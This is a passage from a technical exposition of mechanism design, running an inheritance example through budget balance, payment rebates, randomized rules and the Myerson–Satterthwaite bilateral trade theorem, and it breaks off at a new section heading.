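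### Collusion, disclosure and computation

Another problem with the pivotal mechanism is that it makes honesty best for each agent acting alone, but not for agents who cooperate. In case A, Ben can agree to report 0. Ana then pays 30 instead of 60 and can give him half of what she saves. In case B, the sponsor risks losing much more. If Ana reports 1,000 and Cara reports 0, Ana pays nothing and Cara receives 1,000. Green and Laffont warn that two people can secure a very good outcome for each other in this way by both exaggerating wildly.

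They add that the reward for honesty is very weak in large groups, since one report seldom changes the decision. An honest report is never worse than a false one, but it is often no better. Mitra and Mutuswami point out that queueing mechanisms can therefore have several equilibria, and the same is true for the house. If Cara reports 100 and the other two report 0, she gets the house for free. Neither Ana nor Ben can gain by changing only their own report, because either would have to pay 100 to win. But Ana would lose nothing by reporting 90, which is a good reason to expect her to do so.

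Honest reporting also requires Ana to disclose her full value of 90, although any report above 60 would give her the same result. If Ben owns the garden next door, he now knows how much he might charge her for it. A dishonest mediator who keeps the surplus could invent a bid of 89 and collect 29 more. An auction with a rising price reveals less, because the bidding stops at 60 when Ben drops out, and nobody learns how much more Ana would have paid.

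Calculating the payments also takes more computation. The mediator must find the best allocation for the whole group of $n$ agents, then the best one with each agent left out in turn, for $n+1$ searches in all. For three heirs and ten heirlooms, the extra searches add only 3,072 allocations to the original 59,049. But if there are many goods and synergies, even one search may take too long.

Honesty may no longer be best if the allocation is only nearly optimal and the payments are calculated in the same way. In the earlier example, Ana values the two bedrooms at 10 and 9, and Ben values them at 8 and 2. Suppose a program fills the rooms one at a time, always choosing the highest remaining value. If both are honest, Ana gets the first room and Ben the second. Without Ana, Ben would have had a room worth 8 to him instead of one worth 2, so Ana pays 6 and is left with 4.

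If she reports only 7 for the first room, the program gives her the second room and Ben the first. This does Ben no harm, so she pays nothing and is left with 9. The payments still make her better off when the total is higher, so she lies to correct the program's mistake. This works only if she has guessed Ben's values correctly. If he actually valued the rooms at 2 and 8, the same lie would leave her with 3 instead of 10.

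The mediator can avoid this by fixing a shorter list of allocations before seeing any reports, then finding the best one on that list. For example, the list could be the six ways of assigning three ready-made piles of heirlooms. The Groves argument holds for any fixed list, so each heir would still do best by telling the truth.

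## Staying honest while losing little money or value

In case A, Ana pays 60 under the pivotal mechanism and nobody else receives anything. The heirs can try to get most of this money back while still giving Ana the house, or they can keep all the money and accept that the house may sometimes go to the wrong person.

### Rebates that the recipient cannot influence

Whatever Cara reports, the pivotal mechanism will collect at least 60, because Ana and Ben's reports alone push the price that high. The heirs can therefore promise Cara a share of this 60 without affecting her incentives. The rule that Bailey proposed in 1997 and Cavallo in 2006 applies this idea to everyone. With a single good, each of the $n$ agents receives $1/n$ of the second-highest report among the others:

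| | Others' reports | Rebate | Transfer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 and 30 | 10 | −50 | 40 |
| Ben | 90 and 30 | 10 | +10 | 10 |
| Cara | 90 and 60 | 20 | +20 | 20 |

The rebates return 40 of the 60, so 20 leaves the group. If Ben reported 89 to push up the price, his own rebate would still be 10, and only Cara's would rise. The rebates never add up to more than the price, because removing one report can't raise the second-highest report.

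If $v_1, v_2, v_3$ are the three highest values in order, Cavallo shows that the amount lost is

$$\frac{2}{n}(v_2 - v_3).$$

Nothing would be lost if Cara valued the house at 60, as Ben does. In an example with four agents whose values are 10, 8, 5 and 4, the rule collects 8 and returns 6.5.

Rebates are possible only because the designer knows something about the valuations, in this case that each heir cares only about whether she gets the house herself. Cavallo explains that if agents' preferences over the outcomes were unrestricted, the designer could not return any money.

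The rule leaves Ben with 10, although his third of the house was worth 20 to him. *Strategy-Proof Rule in Probabilistic Allocation Problem of an Indivisible Good and Money* (Hashimoto, 2015) cites Moulin's proof that no strategyproof rule without a lottery can guarantee every heir the value of her equal share.

### The largest share that rebates can guarantee

The Bailey–Cavallo rule does worst when only two people want the good. It then loses $2/n$ of the payment. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, and Moulin (2009), in *Almost budget-balanced VCG mechanisms to assign multiple objects*, independently found the rebates with the best guarantee. Let $y_j$ be the $j$th-highest report among the other $n-1$ agents. For one good, agent $i$'s rebate is

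$$r_i = \sum_{j=2}^{n-1} c_j\,y_j, \qquad c_j = \frac{(-1)^j\,(n-1)}{j\binom{n-1}{j}\,(2^{n-1}-1)}\sum_{k=j}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The most this rule can lose, as a share of the pivotal payment, is

$$\frac{n-1}{2^{n-1}-1}.$$

| Agents | Largest loss, Bailey–Cavallo | Largest loss, optimal rebates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |

In large groups, each additional agent roughly halves the largest loss. With three agents, the formula gives $c_2 = 1/3$, the same as in the Bailey–Cavallo rule, so Ana, Ben and Cara still lose 20.

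A fourth heir, Dora, makes the two rules differ. The optimal rebate is now $\frac{2}{7}y_2 - \frac{1}{7}y_3$. Two heirs have $v_3$ as their $y_2$ and the other two have $v_2$. Three heirs have $v_4$ as their $y_3$ and the fourth has $v_3$. Adding up the rebates and subtracting them from the payment of $v_2$ leaves

$$\frac{3}{7}(v_2 - v_3 + v_4).$$

Since $v_3$ lies between $v_4$ and $v_2$, this is never negative and never more than $\frac{3}{7}v_2$.

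No other rule that treats the heirs alike can guarantee more. To see why, suppose that each heir's value is 0 or 1, and let $f_k$ be the rebate for someone with $k$ rivals who have the value 1. Suppose the rebates always return at least a share $\alpha$ of the payment and never cause a deficit. If fewer than two heirs have the value 1, there is no payment to return, so $f_0$ and $f_1$ must be 0. If two, three or four heirs have the value 1, the payment is 1 and the rebates add up to $2f_2$, $3f_2 + f_3$ and $4f_3$ respectively. The first and last sums must be at least $\alpha$, so $f_2 \geq \alpha/2$ and $f_3 \geq \alpha/4$. The middle sum can't exceed 1, so

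$$\frac{3\alpha}{2} + \frac{\alpha}{4} \leq 1,$$

which means that $\alpha$ is at most 4/7.

The optimal rule has a better guarantee than Bailey–Cavallo but can still lose more. If the first three heirs have their usual values and Dora values the house at 30 or less, Bailey–Cavallo loses 15, and the optimal rule loses less only if Dora's value is below 5. If four agents' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, Bailey–Cavallo loses 10 on average and the optimal rule loses 17. With ten agents, the averages are 1.8 and 0.8. A small family may therefore prefer Bailey–Cavallo, which is simpler, while a large group has good reason to use the optimal rule.

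### Two ways to measure the loss

Guo and Conitzer compare the money lost with the money the pivotal mechanism collects, while Moulin compares the loss with the highest possible total value. In case A, the loss of 20 is a third of the 60 collected but only 22% of the total value of 90. If Ben valued the house at 3 and Cara at 0, the loss would be 2, which is two thirds of the payment but about 2% of the total value. Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, objects to measuring the loss against the payment because the payment can be tiny compared with what the group stands to gain.

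Both measures lead to the same rule and the same guarantee for one good, but they can lead to different rules for several goods. Suppose the three heirs divide two identical cars, and each needs only one. The pivotal mechanism charges both winners the lowest of the three values. If taking part must leave nobody worse off, no rebates can improve the guarantee, and in the worst case the whole value of the cars leaves the group.

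Moulin shows that the largest loss falls to 40% of the total value if the heirs may sometimes lose by taking part. The rebate is then $\frac{3}{5}y_2 - \frac{1}{5}y_1$. With values of 90, 60 and 30, the rebates are 6, 0 and 18, so the group loses 36 instead of 60. But if Ana values a car at 90 and the other two value it at 0, Ben and Cara must each pay 18 and get nothing. The pivotal mechanism collects nothing in this case, so any loss would be infinitely large by Guo and Conitzer's measure, which therefore rules out such charges.

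If nobody may lose by taking part, guarantees become much weaker when goods are plentiful. With $p$ identical goods, the largest loss is

$$\frac{\binom{n-1}{p}}{\sum_{k=p}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}}.$$

For ten agents, this is 1.8% with one good, 49% with five and 90% with eight.

### When the goods differ

If valuations are additive, the heirs can apply the rule for one good to each heirloom separately. This doesn't work for housemates who each need one room, because how much a person would pay for one room depends on whether she could have another.

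Gujar and Narahari (2014), in *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects*, show that rebates based on a weighted sum of the others' reported values can't guarantee that any share of the payments is returned. Suppose there are two rooms, and only Ana and Ben want one. If Ana likes both equally and Ben wants only the first, they don't compete, so there is no payment to return and the weight on Ben's value for the first room must be zero. The same argument applies to the second room, and to Ana's values when Ben wants nothing. But if Ana values the rooms at 3 and 2 and Ben values them at 2 and 1, they do compete, and whoever gets the first room pays 1. None of that payment is returned, because the weights are zero.

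The solution is to base each rebate on payments instead of values. For each agent, the mediator calculates what the pivotal mechanism would collect from the other agents, then what it would collect on average if one of them were removed at random, then two, and so on. The agent's rebate is a weighted sum of these amounts. Gujar and Narahari conjectured that such a rule would match the guarantee for identical goods, and Guo (2012) proved it in *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Heterogeneous-Item Auctions with Unit Demand*. With ten housemates and two rooms, the largest loss is about 7% of the payments.

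### False identities

Rebates also go to people who have no use for the goods, which gives agents a reason to invent participants. Suppose Cara registers nine fictitious relatives who all report 0. There are now twelve registered heirs, and she and the nine each receive a twelfth of 60. Cara collects 50 in total instead of 20, while Ana's and Ben's rebates each fall from 10 to 2.50.

False names are a serious problem for an online platform that anyone can join, but they pose little risk to a family dividing an estate, because the will names the heirs. *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) mentions an existing rebate rule for single-good auctions under which bidders can't gain by using false names.

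### Why exact balance calls for a lottery

Without a lottery, no strategyproof rule can always allocate the good, give people with equal reports equal utility, and balance the payments exactly. This is the 2015 theorem by Kato, Ohseto and Tamura that Zhao extended.

For two heirs, the proof is short. If Ana and Ben report the same amount, one of them gets the house and must pay half of that amount to the other. Of the three possible ties at 30, 60 and 90, one heir must win at least two. Suppose Ana wins the ties at 30 and 60.

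When Ana and Ben both report 30, Ana wins and pays Ben 15. If Ana reports 60 instead and Ben's report stays at 30, she must still win and pay 15, since any other result would give her a reason to lie when her value is 30 or 60. Ben therefore receives 15 in both cases.

When Ana and Ben both report 60, Ana pays Ben 30. If Ben lowers his report to 30, he must still lose and receive 30, for the same reason. But this is the same pair of reports as before, and he can't receive both 15 and 30.

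A lottery avoids the contradiction, because tied heirs can each have half a chance of getting the house without any money changing hands.

### Leaving out one heir at random

The heirs can balance the budget by choosing one of them at random as the *residual claimant*. They ignore this person's report, use the pivotal mechanism for the other two, and give her whatever it collects. Green and Laffont described the idea in 1979, and Faltings developed it in *A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice*. In case A, each of these outcomes has a one-in-three chance:

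| Left out | Who gets the house | Payment to the person left out | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 30 | 60 |
| Ben | Ana | 30 | 90 |
| Cara | Ana | 60 | 90 |

The average total is 80, compared with 70 under Bailey–Cavallo. On average, Ana ends up with 40 and the others with 20 each, so Ben gains 10 compared with Bailey–Cavallo, while Ana and the third person do equally well under both.

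Honesty is still the best strategy because the person left out can't affect the outcome, and the others face an ordinary pivotal mechanism. The heirs must also rule out resale. If Ben could sell the house to Ana afterwards, he would have a reason to bid more than 60.

For one good, the random claimant method loses $v_1 - v_2$ if it leaves out the person with the highest value, so the average loss is

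$$\frac{1}{n}(v_1 - v_2).$$

This is less than the Bailey–Cavallo loss whenever the gap between the two highest values is less than twice the gap between the second and third, as in case A, where both gaps are 30. If Ana valued the house at 150 instead, using a random claimant would lose 30 on average, while Bailey–Cavallo would still lose 20.

The method also works for several goods. In an example from Faltings (2006), four airlines compete for two airport slots, which are worth 18 in total to the two airlines that value them most. In an auction, the airlines would pay 6 and be left with 12. Excluding a random airline instead gives them 15 on average.

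Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues prove in *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms* that the method achieves at least $(n-1)/n$ of the highest possible total value on average, as long as nobody assigns a negative value to any outcome. When agent $i$ is left out, the others get at least as much total value as they would in the efficient allocation. Summing over all $n$ choices of $i$ counts each agent's value $n-1$ times. For one good, this guarantee is better than that of the optimal rebates with three to five agents, but worse with six or more.

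### Trading chances at the second-highest value

Hashimoto proposes a different lottery. Each of the $n$ agents starts with an equal chance of getting the good, and they trade these chances at a price based on the second-highest value. If no two reports are equal, the highest bidder buys the chances of everyone except the second-highest bidder, who keeps their original chance.

In case A, Cara sells her one-in-three chance of getting the house to Ana for 20, a third of 60. Ana now has a two-in-three chance, while Ben keeps his one-in-three chance and pays nothing. Ben sets the price, but he has no reason to manipulate it because he doesn't trade.

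The average utilities are again 40, 20 and 20. When no reports are equal, this rule is the same as a version of the random claimant method that Guo and colleagues analyse, in which everyone pays or receives the average amount and nobody has a special role. Hashimoto's rule does better if several people tie for second place, because it then gives the highest bidder the good for certain.

Hashimoto proves that any other strategyproof rule that makes some agents better off at some values must make someone worse off at the same or other values. Everyone also does at least as well on average as they would with an equal chance of getting the house and no payments. But Ana may pay 20 and then lose the draw, whereas with a residual claimant she never pays without getting the house.

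### Prices set in advance

The heirs can also balance the budget with a fixed price. They draw lots for the house, and the winner decides whether to sell it at that price. If she is willing, the other two get the chance to buy it, in random order. Nobody can influence the price, so nobody has a reason to lie.

| Fixed price | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | 60 |
| Between 30 and 60 | 75 |
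| Between 60 and 90 | 90 |
| Above 90 | 60 |

At a price of 75, Ana always ends up with the house, and no money leaves the group. At 45, Ben keeps the house if he wins the draw, and Cara may sell it to him instead of to Ana. There is no sale at 20, because nobody would sell, or at 100, because nobody would buy. How well the method works depends on how well the heirs can guess the values before anyone reports.

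These are the average utilities in case A under each rule:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal mechanism | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Bailey–Cavallo | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Random claimant | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Fixed price of 45 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 15 | 75 |
| Fixed price of 75 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 90 |

For one buyer and one seller, Hagerty and Rogerson showed in 1987 that, under certain technical conditions, fixed prices are the only way to combine strategyproofness, exact balance and voluntary trade. Strategyproofness requires that neither trader's price depend on that trader's own report. Exact balance requires the buyer to pay what the seller receives, so their shared price can't depend on either report. The price may still be drawn at random, as long as the reports don't affect the draw.

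Drexl and Kleiner (2015) ask which strategyproof rule without a lottery gives two agents the highest average total utility, counting any money that leaves the group as a loss. They find that, for many common distributions of values, the best rule balances the budget and uses a fixed price. Suppose only Ana and Ben inherit, and each is equally likely to value the house at anything from 0 to 100. The efficient allocation is worth 66.7 on average, but the pivotal mechanism leaves them with 33.3. If Ana starts with the house and sells it to Ben for 50 whenever both are willing, they keep 62.5 on average.

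### Withholding goods

Gujar and Narahari credit de Clippel and co-authors with the idea of destroying some of the goods to leave the agents better off. Suppose the heirs to the two identical cars now value a car at 90, 80 and 70. The pivotal mechanism charges each winner 70, so the heirs keep only 30 of the total value of 170. If they destroy one car and use Bailey–Cavallo for the other, they keep 83.3. Destroying one car creates more competition for the other, so the rebates can return more of the payment.

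If the heirs value a car at 90, 60 and 30, however, they would keep a total of 90 with two cars and only 70 with one. Before they see the reports, they must also decide whether to destroy a car, because otherwise someone might lie to change the decision.

The heirs would do better to sell the extra car to a stranger and share the proceeds equally. Moulin describes another option, which he credits to Jason Hartline, where one person gets the first car and also receives what the others pay for the second, so no money leaves the group. If the heirs draw lots to choose that person, the total value averages 166.7 when their values are 90, 80 and 70, and 140 when they are 90, 60 and 30. Destroying goods therefore makes sense mainly if the heirs reject lotteries, can't sell the goods, and don't want to favour one person in advance.

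### Searching for rules by computer

If each agent has only a few possible values, a computer can find the best rule directly. Suppose each of the three heirs can value the house at 0, 30, 60 or 90, so there are 64 possible combinations of reports. For each combination, the rule must specify three probabilities of getting the house and three transfers, for a total of 384 numbers. Exact balance, voluntary participation and honesty are all linear conditions on these numbers, so a computer can quickly find the rule with the highest average total utility by solving a linear program. But the program grows exponentially with the number of agents, and with ten heirs there would be over a million combinations of reports.

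If the heirs reject lotteries, every probability must be 0 or 1. There are then about $3 \times 10^{30}$ ways to decide who gets the house for each combination of reports. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether there is a fast method for finding the best balanced rule without a lottery when the number of agents is fixed. The problem is easy if the budget doesn't have to balance and payments don't count as a loss, because the pivotal mechanism solves it. If no payments are allowed, finding the best rule without a lottery is NP-hard, even when only one agent reports anything. Conitzer wrote the question for a research programme in 2015 and published it in 2026, still as an open problem.

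A computer can also search for rules that apply to any values. The 2023 paper on the lottery ticket hypothesis trains neural networks to calculate rebates for public projects, where a group decides whether to build something everyone can use. It calculates a network's worst case exactly. Earlier work estimated the worst case by testing the network on random values, which can greatly overstate its performance because the sample may miss the worst cases.

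A neural network can produce good rebates without revealing why they work. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* instead has a language model write each rule as a short program. Human-written code corrects any rule that violates a requirement such as strategyproofness, and separate code scores the result. The best programs then go back to the language model for improvement. Corrections can lower a rule's score, so programs that need few of them have an advantage. Applied to rebates for identical goods, the method rediscovered a known rule with a proven guarantee.

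Human insight is still useful for large groups because the neural methods produce certified rules only for small, fixed numbers of agents, as Guo (2026) notes in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*. The paper settles a question open since 2012 by constructing efficient, strategyproof rules for public projects. As the group grows, the rules' largest loss, as a share of the best possible total, approaches zero. Each rule estimates a quantity that depends on everyone's reports by filling in each agent's missing report with someone else's. It then estimates the error in that estimate, the error in the error estimate, and so on. A small extra charge prevents a deficit.

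### A menu of balanced payment rules

*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) keeps the allocation efficient and balances the budget exactly, without a lottery over who gets the good. The agents know that one of several payment rules will apply, but they don't know which one, and nobody knows how likely each rule is. After the agents report, an outside event that nobody can manipulate determines which rule applies.

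In Odahara's example, three bidders report 9, 6 and 1, so the pivotal mechanism would charge the first bidder 6. Under rule A, the first bidder pays 6 and the other two receive 3 each. Under rule B, nobody pays anything. The same construction for case A gives these transfers:

| | Pivotal mechanism | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −60 | −60 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | +30 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | +30 | 0 |
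| Sum | −60 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each heir judges the menu by the worst transfer it could give them. Ana's worst transfer always comes from rule A, and Ben's and Cara's always come from rule B. These transfers equal those of the pivotal mechanism whatever anyone reports, so nobody can improve their worst case by lying.

This result depends entirely on worst-case reasoning. If Ben thinks the two rules are equally likely, he gains by reporting 89, because he would receive 44.50 under rule A and lose nothing under rule B. Even if he considers only the worst case, he is indifferent between reporting 60 and 89. Odahara acknowledges that a lie can tie in the worst case and do better otherwise. The result also fails if everyone knows the exact probabilities, unless the original payments already balanced. A group that uses the menu repeatedly may learn how often each rule applies, and members could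 insure one another against the choice of rule.

Partial knowledge of the probabilities makes the required payments larger. Suppose everyone knows that each rule has a probability of at least 25%. To keep the same incentives, Ana might have to pay 90 under rule A and receive 30 under rule B, while Ben and Cara would each receive 45 under A and pay 15 under B. If the minimum probability were 40%, Ana would have to pay 180 under rule A. With such payments, Ben and Cara could lose money without getting the house, so the menu no longer protects everyone from a loss.

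Odahara considers ordinary rebates more robust if the group can accept some leftover money. The menu is for cases where a law or charter requires exact balance. For a family, the difference between the two rules is also hard to justify. Under rule A all three heirs end up with 30, but under rule B Ana gets the house for free.

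## Exact balance when agents reason about averages, and when they may refuse

A Groves mechanism pays Ana an amount that depends on what Ben and Cara report. If Ben had to fund part of that payment, he would have a reason to change his report, so the payments can't stay within the group. This problem disappears if honesty only has to be best on average, a condition called Bayesian incentive compatibility, which is weaker than strategyproofness. In 1979, Arrow, and separately d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, proposed payments that meet this condition, keep the allocation efficient and sum to zero for every possible set of reports.

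### Paying each agent for her average effect on the others

Suppose that the agents' values are independent random draws from distributions that everyone knows. Let $E_i(\hat v_i)$ be the total value that the other agents would get from their bundles on average if agent $i$ reports $\hat v_i$, the others are honest, and the rule picks the efficient allocation. Fujinaka (2008), in *A Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism for fair division*, writes the transfers of this *expected externality mechanism* as

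$$t_i = E_i(\hat v_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} E_j(\hat v_j).$$

Each agent $i$ receives $E_i$, and each of the other $n-1$ agents pays $E_i/(n-1)$, so the transfers sum to zero.

Agent $i$'s report affects only the first term of her transfer. She therefore chooses the report that maximises the average value of her own bundle plus the average value of everyone else's, which is the average total value. If she is honest, the rule maximises total value whatever the others' values turn out to be, so no lie can raise the average. Because $E_i$ depends only on her own report, the others can fund it without affecting their own incentives.

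Suppose that each heir is equally likely to value the house at anything from 0 to 100. The formulas are shorter if we measure money in hundreds, so that values lie between 0 and 1 and Ana's is 0.9. If only Ana and Ben inherit, a report of $x$ leaves the house to the other heir whenever the other's value is above $x$, so

$$E(x) = \int_x^1 y\,dy = \frac{1-x^2}{2}, \qquad t_1 = \frac{v_2^2 - v_1^2}{2}.$$

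Ana takes the house and pays Ben 22.5. To check that she should be honest, suppose she reports $r$. She wins with probability $r$, and her expected utility is highest at $r = 0.9$ because it equals $0.9r - r^2/2$ plus a constant.

With all three heirs, Ana pays 40.5, Ben receives 10.8 and Cara receives 29.7. Ben gets less than Cara because his higher report made it more likely that he would take the house from someone else. When he knew only his own value, he could expect a utility of 23.9 from the rule, more than the 20 his third of the house was worth to him. But he ends up with about half of that 20, and he envies Cara.

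### Removing the envy as well

Fujinaka's own rule is also balanced, efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible, but it leaves nobody envious. Let $F(w)$ be the probability that an agent's value is below $w$, which must be the same for all agents, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the two highest reports. The highest reporter gets the good and pays each of the others

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(v_1 - \int_{v_2}^{v_1} F(w)\,dw\right).$$

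This amount always lies between $v_2/n$ and $v_1/n$, the range that avoids envy. In case A it is 22.5, so Ana pays 45 in total:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a third of the house | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Utility, expected externality mechanism | 49.5 | 10.8 | 29.7 |
| Utility, Fujinaka's rule | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

To see why honesty is best, suppose an agent with value $v$ raises her report by a small $\varepsilon$. If her report is the highest, she pays each of the $n-1$ others $(1-F(v))\varepsilon/n$ more. If it is the second highest, she receives $F(v)\varepsilon/n$ more. Her report is the highest with probability $F(v)^{n-1}$ and the second highest with probability $(n-1)(1-F(v))F(v)^{n-2}$, so the expected extra payment equals the expected extra receipt. The higher report might also move her past a rival with the same value, but then she doesn't care whether she wins,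 because neither envies the other.

Fujinaka proves that no other rule has these properties if the transfers must be sums of separate functions of the highest report, the second highest, and so on. He credits Muto and Oyama with observing that, when shares are equal, nobody ends up with less than her share was worth to her. In case A, the rule therefore meets all five requirements set out at the start, provided the heirs accept the weaker form of honesty.

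### What everyone has to believe

That weaker form of honesty depends on correct beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben use the expected externality mechanism, but Ana knows that Ben's value is 60. She can report 61, still get the house, and pay 0.6 instead of 22.5. If Ben knows that Ana's value is 90, he can report 0 and receive 40.5. The rule is therefore a poor fit for siblings who have discussed the house for years, and better suited to people who know little about one another but agree on the probabilities.

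The rule also depends on the mediator assuming the right distribution of values. Suppose the mediator assumes that values lie between 0 and 100, while the two heirs know that they lie between 50 and 100. If an heir thinks the other is honest, raising her report increases her chance of winning by twice as much as the mediator assumed, so her best report is 100, whatever her value.

Independence matters for a similar reason. If a high value for Ana makes a high value for Ben more likely, the averages she expects depend on her true value, while the averages in the formula depend on the value she reports.

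### When the owner may refuse

In case B, suppose Ana and Cara use the expected externality mechanism to decide who gets Cara's house. With values of 90 and 30, Ana would take it and pay Cara 36, so Cara would gain 6. But Cara has to decide whether to take part before she knows Ana's value. A person who values the house at $c$ expects a utility of $c^2/2 + 1/6$ from the mechanism. For Cara this is 21.2, so she would rather keep the house, which is worth 30 to her.

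Ana could offer a fixed payment in advance to persuade her. The payment would have to be at least 33.3 to persuade every possible owner, including one who values the house at 100. A buyer who values the house at almost nothing expects only 16.7 from the mechanism, so she wouldn't pay more than that. An outsider would have to pay the remaining 16.7, or 1/6 of the highest possible value.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider one owner and one buyer with independent values, where each value can fall anywhere in some interval and the two intervals overlap. They prove that no Bayesian incentive compatible rule can always produce an efficient allocation while keeping both traders willing to take part, whatever their values, and using no outside money.

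The pivotal mechanism provides a short proof. Take any efficient rule under which honesty is best on average. Let $q(v)$ be the probability that a buyer with value $v$ gets the house, and $U(v)$ her expected gain. She could always imitate a buyer with value $v'$, so

$$U(v) \geq U(v') + (v - v')\,q(v').$$

The same is true with $v$ and $v'$ exchanged, so $U$ must rise at the rate $q(v)$. Efficiency determines $q(v)$, so the buyer's expected gains under any two such rules can differ only by a constant, and the same holds for the seller's.

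When both values range from 0 to 1, a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 gain nothing from the pivotal mechanism. The constants therefore can't be lower if everyone is to take part willingly, and no other rule of this kind has a smaller average deficit. The pivotal mechanism's deficit equals the whole gain from each sale, so its average deficit is positive whenever a worthwhile sale is possible.

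Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate the smallest subsidy for any two overlapping intervals. If $F_S$ and $F_B$ are the distributions of the seller's and buyer's values, it is

$$\int (1-F_B(t))\,F_S(t)\,dt,$$

taken from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest. For uniform values from 0 to 1, this is $\int_0^1 (1-t)\,t\,dt = 1/6$.

The theorem also rules out covering deficits in some cases with surpluses in others, because the deficit is positive on average. If a rule's budget does balance on average and values are independent, the rule can be made to balance exactly, by a result of Börgers and Norman that Odahara cites. One way is to pay each agent her expected transfer given her own report, and have the other agents share the difference between that expected transfer and its average.

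The theorem applies to haggling as well as to formal rules, because a mediator could replace any bargaining procedure by asking both people for their values and then acting as each of them would have acted. If someone could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained by behaving differently in the original bargaining. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, uses the same reasoning for negotiations over several assets: if no efficient mechanism meets the conditions, then no efficient negotiation can meet them either, whether it has one round of offers or many.

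The impossibility result requires every value in each trader's interval to be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. Selling at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is efficient, truthful and balanced. If every value between each trader's two values also has even a small probability, some worthwhile sales don't happen at this price, and no other truthful, balanced and voluntary rule makes all of them happen.

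### How much trade survives

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales have to fail. When values are uniform from 0 to 1, the gains that buyers and sellers must receive to report honestly limit which sales can happen. A buyer with value $v$ has an expected gain equal to the sum of $q(x)$ over all $x$ below $v$. Averaging over all buyers counts $q(x)$ once for each buyer with a value above $x$, and these are a share $1-x$ of all buyers. A trade with a buyer of value $v$ therefore adds $1-v$ to the gains that buyers must receive. By the same argument, a trade with a seller of value $c$ adds $c$ to the gains that sellers must receive. The total surplus from trade must cover both, so the average of $v-c$ over all trades must be at least the average of $1-v+c$. The buyer's value must therefore exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average across trades.

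If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average difference would be only 1/3. The cheapest way to raise it is to give up the sales that gain least. If the traders skip every sale with a gain below $d$, the average gain of the remaining sales is $(1+2d)/3$, which reaches 1/2 when $d = 1/4$. The total gain falls from 1/6 to

$$\int_{1/4}^1 g\,(1-g)\,dg = \frac{9}{64}.$$

A simple procedure achieves this. Each person writes down a price, and if the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for $\frac{2}{3}c + \frac{1}{4}$ and the buyer offers $\frac{2}{3}v + \frac{1}{12}$, so they trade exactly when $v - c \geq 1/4$. Cara would ask for 45 and Ana would offer 68.3, so the house would sell for 56.7. If Ana valued the house at 50, she would offer only 41.7, and they would not trade even though trading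 would create a gain of 20. Both people misstate their values, but a mediator could get the same results from honest reports by applying these formulas to them.

| | Pairs who trade | Average gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade with a subsidy | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Splitting the difference | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| A coin toss decides who names a final price | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |

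The best balanced rule thus misses almost half of the worthwhile sales but loses only a sixth of the gain. A fixed price does nearly as well and is strategyproof, so the traders gain little from a rule that relies on correct beliefs.

Other distributions can be worse. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best balanced and voluntary rule always keeps at least half of the full gain if the two values are independent. No higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had shown only that the best guarantee lay between 32% and 74%. In the cases closest to one half, the seller has a substantial chance of having the lowest possible value, and the buyer of having the highest. The surplus from a sale between two such people pays for sales where only one of them has an extreme value, and all other gains are lost.

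The best rule can be complicated, so simpler rules are also of interest. Liu and colleagues report that letting a coin toss decide who names a final price guarantees at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of the full gain, but in some cases achieves no more than 44%. McAfee showed in 2008 that a suitable fixed price achieves at least half of the full gain if the buyer's median value is above the seller's.

### What people do when they can talk

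In experiments, people who can talk trade more than the theorem predicts. In *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989), some pairs of subjects traded by submitting sealed bids and splitting the difference, while others bargained face to face. The face-to-face pairs captured nearly all of the possible gains. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) compared pairs who bid without contact with pairs who first exchanged written messages or spoke in person. Communication raised the gains above the theoretical maximum, largely because many pairs agreed on one price, which both then bid.

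The theorem still applies when people talk, since talking is just another bargaining procedure. The subjects must therefore have departed from its assumptions about behaviour, for example by telling the truth when a lie would have earned them more. That is encouraging for Ana and Cara, who have to get along afterwards. It is weaker evidence for two companies whose negotiators are accountable for every dollar, because subjects in an experiment trade imaginary goods for modest sums.

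*Efficient incentives with social preferences* (Daske and March, 2024) considers agents who care about one another's payoffs but don't know exactly how much the others care. It shows that a designer can use this uncertainty to make agents willing to take part, and that groups of at least three can then solve any allocation problem with balanced payments. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops the assumption of quasilinear utility and finds that efficient trade is usually possible if private information doesn't affect the traders' utility too strongly.

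### How ownership decides the matter

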